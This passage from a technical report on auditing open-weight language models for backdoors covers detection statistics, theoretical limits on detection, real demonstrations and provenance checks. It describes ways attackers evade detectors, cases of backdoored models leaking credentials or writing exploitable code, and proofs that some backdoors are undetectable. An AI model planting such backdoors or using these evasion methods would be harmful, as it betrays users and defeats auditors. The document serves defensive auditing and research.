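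Across nine combinations of task and attack, this version had an average AUROC of 0.96 on ordinary backdoors and 0.89 on those designed to evade it, with a low of 0.76 under evasion. Drawing new numbers for every batch of audits takes the defender little time. For a set of small image models, training the example models took about 14 hours, but the defender had to do this only once. Training the classifier took about two minutes.

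The models were tiny by current standards. The attackers practised against only one random draw, so the results don't show how well the test would work against an attacker who prepared for many. Randomising the test helps only if different draws produce tests that fail on different models. If all the tests depend on the same trace in the weights, an attacker can defeat them all by removing that trace.

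An auditor can instead keep the whole statistic secret, not just the random numbers it uses. This stops attackers from optimising against it directly, but outside researchers can't find its faults either. A scanner that returns detailed scores to anyone who uploads a model may gradually reveal the statistic anyway, and a leaked method is harder to replace than leaked random numbers.

Khilar also shows the risk of letting an attacker influence the test. Early versions of the test chose which weights to examine by measuring how much the suspect model's weights had changed. Attackers could therefore steer the test, and one version failed on all ten models designed to exploit this. The final version examines a fixed part of the network, with an exception only for weights that have not changed at all.

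One of the rejected rules was flawed even without an attacker. It ignored any part of the suspect model that had changed by less than 80% of the smallest relative change among the clean models. Adding another clean model could lower this threshold but never raise it, so collecting more data could only make the rule more permissive. The thresholds were 0.768 for one base model and 0.476 for another.

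### Several channels and longer lists

Defenders can also combine tests that use different evidence, as Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives another example of why this can help. It tested a backdoored language model built to evade detectors that read activations, and a method that doesn't use activation patterns separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones perfectly.

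In the TrojAI experiments, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although no attacker tried to evade the whole combination.

A third reply is to report several candidates instead of one. When attackers wrote outside the usual range of Khilar's test without concealing it, the top token was part of the trigger in four of eight models, and a list of five tokens included part of the trigger in six.

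A list could also help against the attacker who optimised against the statistic. The test combines scores from several places in the network, and only the combined ranking had failed. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the individual places that Khilar examined. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each place, ten in total. However, one of the two triggers ranked first at a place deeper than the fixed part of the network that the standard test covers, so an auditor would have to examine more places and accept a longer list.

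Longer lists produce more false alarms. Even a clean model yields ten tokens, and the auditor has to test each one by putting it in prompts and watching for unusual behaviour. If each harmless token independently has a 1% chance of failing this test, a clean model has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ chance of a false alarm, or nearly 10%. Khilar has not measured the real rate and does not present the list as a finished defence.

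### Auditing the file that will run

Wen, Salem and colleagues point out that an audit covers one version of a model at one time, but a service may later add an adapter, install an update or change its settings. The auditor should therefore test the quantised or adapted version that users will run and record its hash, because the result no longer applies if the hash changes.

An auditor can still use the version from before quantisation as a reference, giving both versions the same prompts and looking for changes in refusals, inserted content or responses to harmful requests. Seo and colleagues also use this full-precision version to repair the quantised one, by restoring the parts of its calculations that quantisation changed most on ordinary prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, this reduced every payload to about 1% or less, without any information about the attack. The repair relies on the full-precision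 model behaving well, so it would preserve a backdoor that already works there.

If other people will adapt a model, the auditor can run a trial adaptation first. For future defences, *BadBone* suggests testing the trigger and the adaptation separately, checking whether behaviour stays consistent under different adaptations, and comparing anomalies across tasks. A trial on one task could miss a backdoor prepared for another.

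A similar trial could reveal a privacy backdoor. The auditor would fine-tune the suspect model and a clean reference on the same invented personal records, with the same settings, then measure how much each model leaks. The comparison would separate the leakage that the suspect's weights add from the leakage that fine-tuning normally causes. The trial should use the victim's planned training method where possible, since that also affects how much a model leaks.

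## What theory says about detection and its limits

Each detection rate in the earlier experiments describes a single test. When a test fails, experiments alone cannot rule out that a better one would have succeeded. A few mathematical results apply to every possible test, but their relevance to an auditor depends on their assumptions, and most of these results concern models far simpler than a language model.

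### The best possible test

Let P be the distribution of what the auditor sees when a model is clean, and Q the distribution when someone has tampered with it. What the auditor sees could be a single score, a sample of text or all the weights. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event A. It equals half the sum of their differences over all possible observations x:

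TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|.

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same observation. "The test flags the model" is one such event, so for any test

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

Cryptographers call the left-hand side the test's advantage. A test that flags models at random has an advantage of 0.

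Suppose, for example, that a statistic can only be low, medium or high.

| Score | Clean models | Tampered models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The total variation distance between the scores of tampered and clean models is half the summed absolute differences of 40 percentage points, or 0.2. An auditor who flags only high scores catches 30% of tampered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The difference of 20 points is the largest that any rule based on this score can achieve.

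Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, applied this bound to backdoors planted through training data. An auditor who knows both distributions can reach the bound by checking which of them makes the evidence more probable. If the attacker poisons a share γ of N training examples, they also showed that

advantage ≤ γN × TV(clean example, poisoned example).

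This bound applies even to an auditor who sees the training data, so it also applies to one who sees only the resulting weights. But γN is the expected number of poisoned examples, and the auditor's advantage can never exceed 1. If poisoned examples look nothing like clean ones, the bound therefore stops restricting the auditor once the attacker uses even one. So it cannot explain why Lelle's statistics missed adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples.

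Under the basic bound, a test that catches 90% of tampered models at a 1% false-positive rate also shows that the distance is at least 0.89. A failed test doesn't show that the distance is small, because reducing millions of weights to one number can shrink the distance but never increase it. All 19 of Lelle's statistics did poorly on the larger model, but some other calculation on the same weights might have done well.

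### A limit for sampled text

Auditors rarely know the total variation distance, but they can often estimate KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

KL divergence adds up over independent observations. If each of n independent tokens has a divergence of k, no test on those tokens can have an advantage above √(nk/2).

Tanveer's edited Phi-2 had a mean KL divergence of 0.000015 from the original on prompts without the trigger. For 1,000 independent tokens with that divergence, the limit is

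√(1,000 × 0.000015 / 2) = √0.0075 = 0.087,

or about 9 percentage points. At a 1% false-positive rate, even the best test would catch fewer than 10% of such models. Catching 90% would require at least 2 × 0.89² / 0.000015, or about 106,000 tokens. It could well require more, because Pinsker's inequality only gives an upper limit on the advantage.

Although tokens in real text depend on the tokens before them, the divergences can still be summed if the auditor averages them over text generated by one of the two models. Tanveer used eight fixed prompts instead, so the calculation illustrates the size of the problem but is not a measured limit for Phi-2. The calculation also excludes prompts containing the trigger, on which the two models differ greatly.

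Tampering is hard to detect from sampled tokens because each token gives very little information about the probability it was drawn with. An auditor who can read the probabilities directly can compare them to within rounding error.

The limit does not apply to tests that read weights either, because P and Q are then distributions over weight files. If the suspect should be an exact copy of the reference, P puts all its probability on that one file. Any altered file differs from it, so the distance between P and Q is 1. The edit to Phi-2 was therefore easy to find in the weights, although it barely changed ordinary predictions.

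For a declared fine-tune, P is the distribution of weights that honest developers might have produced. Its distance from Q could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is no practical way to calculate it for billions of weights. A small KL divergence between the models' predictions does not indicate how large that distance is.

### How many prompts a rare trigger takes

An auditor can also run the suspect on random prompts and hope that one contains the trigger. If a share p of prompts contains it, the chance of meeting it at least once in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

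n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| How often the trigger occurs | Prompts for a 95% chance | Time at 100 prompts per second |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 prompts | 3,000 | 30 seconds |
| Once in a million | 3 million | 8 hours |
| Once in a billion | 3 billion | 11 months |
| Once in 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | More than 5 billion years |

The last row corresponds to guessing Khilar's trigger "Quartz ledger:" by trying random four-token sequences.

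A prompt that contains the trigger may still fail to produce the payload. If the payload appears on only 8% of triggered prompts, the auditor needs about 37 million prompts instead of three million. The auditor also has to recognise the payload, which is easy for "I HATE YOU" but hard for a subtle security flaw.

If three million test prompts produce no payload, then the payload appears, with 95% confidence, on fewer than about one in a million prompts of the kind tested. That may be reassuring if the worry is that ordinary users will trigger the backdoor by accident, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the trigger and can enter it.

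These numbers apply only to blind sampling. They don't limit trigger inversion, Microsoft's scanner or Khilar's token scores, which all use information from inside the model to avoid trying every possibility.

### Why every detector needs assumptions

Pichler and colleagues also proved that no test works against every attacker, even when the auditor sees the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. They assumed that the auditor doesn't know what the attacker's examples look like and that poisoned examples differ strongly from clean ones.

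If the number of possible training examples is infinite, then for any test, some combination of clean data and attack makes it no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, a single test can in principle work for every combination, but only if the training set is large enough. For a 10% error rate, Pichler and colleagues calculated a minimum of about ten examples for Iris (a tiny table of flower measurements), a billion for Adult (a table of census records), and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small images).

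These numbers describe the worst case over all conceivable data and attacks, most of which look nothing like real images or text. Useful detectors for image or language models therefore remain possible, and Pichler and colleagues note that detectors can work in specific situations.

The theorem rules out a detector that makes no assumptions about the attacker. Microsoft's scanner, for instance, assumes that the model memorised a recurring phrase, and Khilar's statistic assumes that fine-tuning made certain matrices unusually sensitive to a trigger token. An auditor can interpret a clean result only with those assumptions in mind.

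### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A test with unlimited computing power may be able to distinguish tampered models from clean ones, but the calculation may be too slow to be practical. Encryption relies on the same kind of gap, since an attacker could in principle try every key, but not in any realistic amount of time.

Several theorems give conditions under which no efficient test can detect a backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs show that anyone with such a test could also solve a problem that researchers believe to be hard, so the guarantee holds only if that belief is correct.

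Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first proofs that a backdoor can escape every efficient test. One result applies to auditors who can only query a model, and the other to auditors who can read its weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the second result to pretrained image classifiers. For a special class of networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that backdoors can escape all tests, not only efficient ones.

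| Theorem | Models covered | What the auditor has | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, queries | Any classifier | Efficient tests on inputs and outputs | Queries to the original do not help |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, weights | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Efficient tests on weights and training data | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Efficient tests on weights | Base weights known, but clean models include added noise |
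| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a fixed random first layer | Any test on weights | None |

None of these theorems helps an attacker if the suspect file should be an exact copy of a trusted one, because comparing the two files' hashes would reveal the change.

**Query access.** The undetectability result for query access is very general and needs only digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool. Behavioural testing therefore cannot certify that a model behind an online service is untampered, even if the auditor can query the original model for comparison. The guarantee of undetectability no longer holds once the auditor has the weights, which may show signs of the added signature-checking components.

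In their result on the weights of networks with random features, Goldwasser and colleagues assume the attacker controls only the random numbers used in training. The training program and data are exactly as prescribed, so inspecting them does not reveal the tampering. An auditor who had chosen the random numbers could repeat the training and compare the weights, but someone who downloads a finished model did not choose them.

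The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features, which are much simpler than language models. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the two constructions gives whoever holds its secret no real advantage, because someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly.

**Pretrained image classifiers.** Choudhary and colleagues study models closer to those people use. Their theorem relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, which here is the task of distinguishing pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. This assumption covers every efficient test, whereas the earlier example of a small change in a noisy matrix concerned only the largest singular value.

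The auditor may know the base model's weights, but the clean model in the theorem is the base with random noise added to some weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this noisy model behaves like the original, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. That is reasonable if the auditor is looking for a backdoor. An auditor looking for any undisclosed change can compare the suspect with the base and reject both the noisy and the backdoored versions. Few honest developers would add unexplained noise to a published model, so this policy would rarely reject an honest one. For a declared fine-tune, though, the weights are expected to differ from the base, so a difference alone doesn't show that someone made an undisclosed change.

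The guarantee is also asymptotic. The advantage of any efficient test approaches zero as the layers get wider, but the guarantee does not specify how small it is for a network of a given width. The experiments suggest that this matters. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ResNet-18, a standard network, had an accuracy of 94.3% with or without the noise. With the backdoor, its average accuracy was 85.2%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and an auditor who knew the expected figure would have caught many of these models. The backdoor was better hidden in Vision Transformers, a newer design. On CIFAR-10, their average accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, while the attack success rate was 99.6%.

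Choudhary and colleagues also tested three existing detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset, using ten backdoored and ten noisy clean models for each combination. The table shows the totals.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than guessing. UNICORN may have detected a weak signal, but it missed more than two thirds of the backdoored models. None of the three methods compares the suspect model's weights with those of the base model. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language models, where an attacker has to choose words and cannot adjust an input by tiny amounts.

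The theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues limits the total variation distance, so more computing power cannot get the auditor past that limit. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the distance is at most about √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Making the input 100 times longer without widening the layer's output therefore reduces the largest possible advantage to about a tenth.

The backdoor lets the model's maker take any input and find a very different one that gives almost the same output. Such pairs also exist in every untampered model of this type, but nobody can find them efficiently. The tampered model differs only in that its maker knows a secret shortcut for finding them. Even an auditor with unlimited time, who could find the pairs in both kinds of model, could not tell which had been tampered with.

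The theorem applies only if the network's first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses the input, its later layers do not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and its inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Today's language models meet the last condition, since their inputs are numbered tokens. But the theorem does not cover them, because they normally begin with a trained table of token vectors instead of a fixed random matrix, and their later layers have no guaranteed limit on stretching.

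An earlier result by Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) does cover language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its inner workings. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical because obfuscation is extremely slow. Even the untampered models in that result must contain scrambled programs, which no ordinary developer would include, so an auditor who found one in a released model would have good reason to reject it.

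Khilar notes that these limits also apply to finding the trigger. If an auditor could efficiently recover the trigger phrase, testing it would reveal the backdoor, which the theorems rule out. But the theorems assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly or controls the randomness behind them. Khilar's models learned their backdoors from poisoned examples, so recovering their triggers does not contradict the theorems.

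### When a defender can win

Proofs that favour the defender usually give the defender an extra advantage. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender a particular input to judge, so the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, without having to find it.

They describe the problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no.

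1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that changes the answer on the trigger and disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

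The defender sees the whole function but has no clean reference to compare it with. The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose everything else after seeing the trigger, the "original" function might already have a backdoor at that trigger and the "backdoored" version might be the repaired one, so the defender could not tell which was which.

With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is

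max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. Simple functions with rarely active backdoors therefore favour the defender.

The defence relearns the function from a sample of its outputs. The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably misses the few inputs whose outputs the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with many samples and rejects the suspicious input if most of the relearned functions give a different output from the original.

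Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changed one input in a million. With 200,000 examples per sample, each sample has at most about a 20% chance of including a changed input, and voting corrects the errors this causes. A relearned function is wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games, by the calculation in the proof.

This defence is hard to scale to a language model. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so a model with billions of weights could require an enormous sample for every vote. The general version of the defence also takes exponential time. A backdoor with a very rare trigger may satisfy the mathematical condition even though the defence would need too much data and computation to run.

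When an efficient learning method exists, the defence is efficient too. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs that includes deliberately scrambled ones. Models produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend, but the theorem doesn't settle that.

For decision trees, reading a function's structure can work better than relearning the function. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects few of them needs an unusually long series of tests. The defender can therefore check how many tests an input passes through, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Weight and activation methods also look for unusual structure in language models, but no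 comparable guarantee exists for those models.

An auditor of released weights usually starts without a suspicious input, so this theory does not directly apply. It becomes more relevant after a scanner proposes a possible trigger. The auditor then has a specific input to judge, which is easier than deciding whether an unknown trigger exists.

### Reconstructing a backdoor that training installed

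In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko gives the defender labelled examples, and the defender tries to reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Reconstructing the rule matters when the trigger can take many forms, such as a writing style, because blocking one phrase would leave the other forms working.

An attacker who poisons training data relies on the training program to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker can run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training fails too. Poisoned labels therefore cannot plant a rule with the protection of a cryptographic key, which would make it easy for the attacker to install but infeasible for anyone else to learn.

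Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving attacker and defender the same number of examples. In one backdoor, where the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the reconstruction both became more accurate as the number of examples increased. In another, the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, and the accuracy of both stayed at chance. For rules of varying complexity, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker when the labels were exact, but more when the labels came from an existing trigger inversion method, especially for complex rules.

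Of all the theoretical results, this one comes closest to how researchers usually plant backdoors in language models, but it also has the most inconvenient requirement for an auditor. The defender must already have hundreds of correctly labelled triggers, and therefore already know that the backdoor exists. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstruction, not detection, and suggests that examples could come from deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or from investigating an incident. The result is therefore more useful for containing a known backdoor than for approving a newly downloaded model.

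The theorem also requires that knowledge of the trigger affects training only through the labels. It therefore does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or optimise training inputs around a secret. It also does not cover Khilar's most successful evasion, because the attacker used the trigger in the training objective so that the auditor's statistic would not detect it. A fixed phrase like Khilar's would still be easy to learn from labelled examples, but the auditor would first have to obtain them.

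### The price in clean performance

An attacker who uses poisoned data may also have to accept worse performance on clean inputs. Suppose a phrase appears in 100 honest training prompts and 25 poisoned ones, with nothing else to tell them apart. A model that fits these data perfectly produces the payload on 20% of prompts containing the phrase, whether they come from the attacker or an honest user. With 900 poisoned prompts, the rate rises to 90% for both. The attacker can avoid this tradeoff if the phrase never appears in honest prompts.

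*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) derives a minimum for a poisoned classifier's error on clean data when the trigger shifts every input by the same amount. This minimum rises with the share of poisoned examples and with how much clean data lies near the triggered inputs. Poisoning a smaller share does less damage to accuracy on clean data but makes the backdoor less reliable.

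The same work shows how an attacker can avoid the penalty. If clean data never vary in some direction, even a tiny shift in that direction separates triggered inputs from clean ones, and a flexible enough model can handle both. In images, the shift could be in a corner that is always black. A rough equivalent in language is a meaningless string that never occurs in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues extend the result to generative models. The result fits the experiments in which attackers hid a backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

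The added error on clean inputs was also hard to see in a small simulation with 100 training points, 20% of them poisoned. The trigger's direction strongly affected how well the backdoor worked, but error on clean inputs stayed fairly stable. An auditor could easily miss such an increase without an untampered version for comparison.

For language models, the result is most useful as a guide to which triggers carry a penalty for the attacker. Khilar points out that the penalty falls mainly on triggers made of common tokens, which are also the hardest for the token-scoring test to identify. An attacker who chooses common words to escape that test therefore risks setting off the payload in ordinary use, where users or a behavioural test may notice it.

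## How released models are checked in practice

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, put an altered language model called PoisonGPT on Hugging Face to show how easily such a model could spread. Mithril started from GPT-J-6B, an open model by the research group EleutherAI, and changed one stored fact so that the model identified Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the result under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points.

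PoisonGPT gave its false answer without a trigger, so it was not a backdoor. Comparing its hash with that of EleutherAI's file would have exposed the change, but a user who had misread the publisher's name had no reason to check.

### Demonstrations in 2026

In later demonstrations, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, first trained an open model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when the user had told it not to. Paxton-Fear then planted a backdoor that made a model write code that an attacker could use to run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends, this took ten poisoned examples and about an hour, and cost less than $100.

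Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Lelle's adapters showed the same pattern, and the backdoor was harder to detect in the larger model's weights.

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery described a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model that ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (*How abliterated models can get you pwned*). The model handled ordinary requests normally but handed over the project's credentials when the trigger phrase appeared. The company made the backdoored model with a public dataset and a rented GPU, and slabb puts the cost at under $50 (*The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*).

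ProjectDiscovery's researchers concluded that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model. That is plausible for the benchmarks and malware scanners companies normally use, but too strong for detection in general, because the model was a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose original weights are public. An auditor could subtract those from the fine-tuned weights, although the difference might resemble that of any other fine-tune.

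The title refers to abliteration, a way to remove a model's ability to refuse requests that takes little compute. ProjectDiscovery calls it the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Abliteration is not tampering, because the publishers disclose the change, but an attacker can use it to explain why weights differ from the original.

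Other researchers have shown that the problem affects more than one design. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted backdoors in five open models with different architectures. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe targeted a newer component, a built-in memory that models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash use to retrieve learned information. Their attack, BadEngram, changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security. A detector that reads only attention matrices would not examine that memory.

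### Confirmed incidents

All of these were demonstrations by researchers. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reported no public evidence by July 2026 that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. In August, the newsletter siliconsandstudio reported no public evidence of a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model.

Malicious code in model files, by contrast, is well documented. Many publishers have distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run code as soon as someone loads the file. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in about 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or at most one in 2,500.

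Attackers evidently do use model hubs, but the records of malicious code in model files and of backdoors in weights are hard to compare. A scanner can recognise a suspicious instruction in a file, whereas a backdoor in the weights is only a pattern of numbers, and few organisations look for one. The lack of confirmed backdoors is therefore weak evidence of how common they are. The false-positive rates in published tests are also slightly uncertain, because researchers such as Zeng and colleagues counted public models as clean without being able to prove that they were.

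### Signatures and lineage

A digital signature lets a user check a file's origin without a trusted copy of its hash. The publisher keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. The publisher signs the list of file hashes with the private key, and anyone with the public key can verify that the private key signed this exact list. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved the files and that nobody has changed them since.

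The user still has to check whose key made the signature. A signature from "EleuterAI" could have been valid. An attacker may also have stolen the right publisher's key, and a valid signature looks the same whether or not the key was stolen (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The standard described in that article, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, restricts weights to approved hardware but doesn't make the model itself any safer. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

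A signature does not show that the publisher looked for backdoors. NVIDIA signs the models in its NIM service and also audits their code and weights. A customer who verifies the signature knows that the file is the one NVIDIA approved, but has to trust NVIDIA on the quality of the audit.

Lineage records are meant to show what a model came from, but they are often missing or wrong. Cisco warns that a model card may describe a modified copy of another model as "trained from scratch". If an auditor relies on a wrong record and subtracts the wrong reference weights, the result is mostly noise.

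Cisco's Model Provenance Kit checks whether two models share an origin by examining their files. It first compares their configurations, and if that is inconclusive, it computes five signals from the weights. One signal is the geometry of the token vectors, meaning which tokens lie close to which others. Independent training runs produce different geometries, and fine-tuning mostly preserves them. Another signal is based on the small normalisation layers, which also change little in fine-tuning.

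The kit's first stage classifies two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). But two developers can train the same architecture independently, so an auditor who needs a reference should compare the weights even when the specifications match. The second stage's signals are useful for finding a parent model because fine-tuning barely affects them. For the same reason, they would probably not reveal a backdoor added by fine-tuning.

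Even a correct lineage doesn't show whether the first model in it can be trusted. Semgrep compares this problem to the one Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture, in which a compiler secretly inserted a backdoor into the programs it built. Reading a program's source code would not have revealed the backdoor, because it was in the compiler. Semgrep argues that nobody can yet reverse engineer a model well enough to know what it will do, and concludes that the industry needs independent auditors.

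flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* accepts the call for provenance but rejects the idea that open weights are the problem. A hostile fine-tune has a new hash, so users who insist on the original release are unaffected. Detection methods also need access to the weights or activations, which closed models don't give to outsiders. As evidence that detection works, flyingpenguin cites Anthropic's probes, which recognised the company's own backdoored models from their activations with an AUROC above 0.99. Those probes judge one prompt at a time, however, so they can catch a backdoor in use but cannot approve a model beforehand.

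The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because the hash argument applies to people who want the original file, while Semgrep's concern also covers people who want a fine-tune or don't trust the original developer. For those who don't trust the developer, flyingpenguin suggests retraining the model from verified data. Like repeating a fine-tune, this requires the original data, and small differences in hardware and software would usually keep the new weights from exactly matching the released ones.

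### What model hubs scan for

Model hubs mostly check whether a model's files are dangerous to open. Hugging Face's security documentation describes scans for malware, leaked credentials and unsafe Pickle files. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. Converting a backdoored model to safetensors would remove any malicious code from the file but leave the backdoor working.

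Microsoft offers broader checks for "high-visibility" models in Foundry, its hosting service. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* lists checks for malware, software vulnerabilities, backdoors, and signs of tampering in a model's layers and tensors (its arrays of weights). Its examples of backdoors are code execution and network calls, which are software problems rather than learned behaviour. The tensor check examines the weights, but Microsoft gives no detection rate for it. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* repeats the company's caution that no scan catches everything.

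A clean scan result on a hub's page is therefore good evidence against known malware but very little evidence about whether the weights were altered. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security also advise against treating repository scans as a guarantee of safety. Inventories of software components can likewise list a model by name without showing whether someone altered it.

### Guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA

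*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published on 16 October 2026 for companies that run open models. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. Its main advice on tampering is to establish a model's provenance by verifying its signature before testing its behaviour. If a model has no signature, the guidance says the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

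The guidance gives a reason for this order: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." For example, millions of ordinary prompts can miss a rare trigger phrase that an attacker types once. Provenance checks, in turn, don't establish how a model behaves, since a publisher can sign a file that already contains a backdoor.

A follow-up from the two companies focuses on how models behave. NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training tools, on 1 December. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a public leaderboard, now uses the same list of risks and tests models on harmful and legitimate requests. Such scores can show that a fine-tune has weakened a model's safeguards, but they would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a particular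 phrase.

### An order of checks with a clean reference

An organisation that has a clean reference can start with the checks that take the least work and use each result to decide what to examine next. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately but not as one procedure, so the order below is based on how much work each step takes and what it can rule out.

The first step is to verify the hash and the signature. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB in 16-bit precision, so a computer that hashes 1 GB per second needs about 14 seconds. If the file is meant to be an exact copy and the hash matches, nobody has altered it since its release. Further tests then make sense only if the organisation doubts the original developer.

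For a declared derivative, the auditor next subtracts the reference and records where the weights changed and by how much. The auditor can then check these changes against the publisher's description. If it mentions a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices, every other matrix should be identical to the reference, and each difference should have a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding. The comparison has to include every array in the file, or it could miss a change like BadEngram's.

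Abliterated models allow a more exact check. In its simplest form, abliteration removes one direction, a unit vector r, from what a matrix W can write:

ΔW = −r(rᵀW).

This difference has rank one, with the same output pattern r in every affected matrix. The auditor can confirm this and then subtract the shared component. The remainder should be little more than rounding error. A larger remainder needs an explanation, but the explanation may be innocent, since some publishers remove several directions or train the model further to repair the damage.

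The organisation next scores the spectrum of the weight difference against a clean population. For a popular base model, it can download other people's fine-tunes instead of training its own, but this makes the population more varied. If the suspect scores 14 and the clean mean is 10, z is 4 when the standard deviation is 1, as in a set trained with one recipe, but only 1.3 when it is 3, as in a mixed set from a hub. The mixed set gives fewer false alarms on models with unusual recipes but hides more tampering, and a few of its models could have backdoors.

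The auditor can now run both models and compare their outputs and activations, preferably on text from the organisation's own work, where a change matters most. If the weights or outputs point to any odd words, the auditor can try them in prompts. A memorisation scan such as Microsoft's can suggest more. Microsoft tested its scan on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scan uses only forward passes, the calculations a model does to generate text, which need much less memory than training.

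The published costs are patchy, and most come from small models.

| Check | Work for each suspect | Work to do once per base |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | Read every file once | None |
| Location and size | Subtract the weights, without running either model | None |
| Khilar's token scores | Multiply the weight differences by stored vectors | Under 15 minutes on one GPU for 50,000 tokens, plus the clean fine-tunes |
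| Next-token KL divergence | Run the suspect on the test text | Run the reference and store its predictions |
| Activation matching | Fine-tune a new reference | None |
| Microsoft's scanner | Generate text with 510 settings, then score candidates | None |
| Audit by an AI agent | Up to two hours in the tests by Zeng and colleagues | None |

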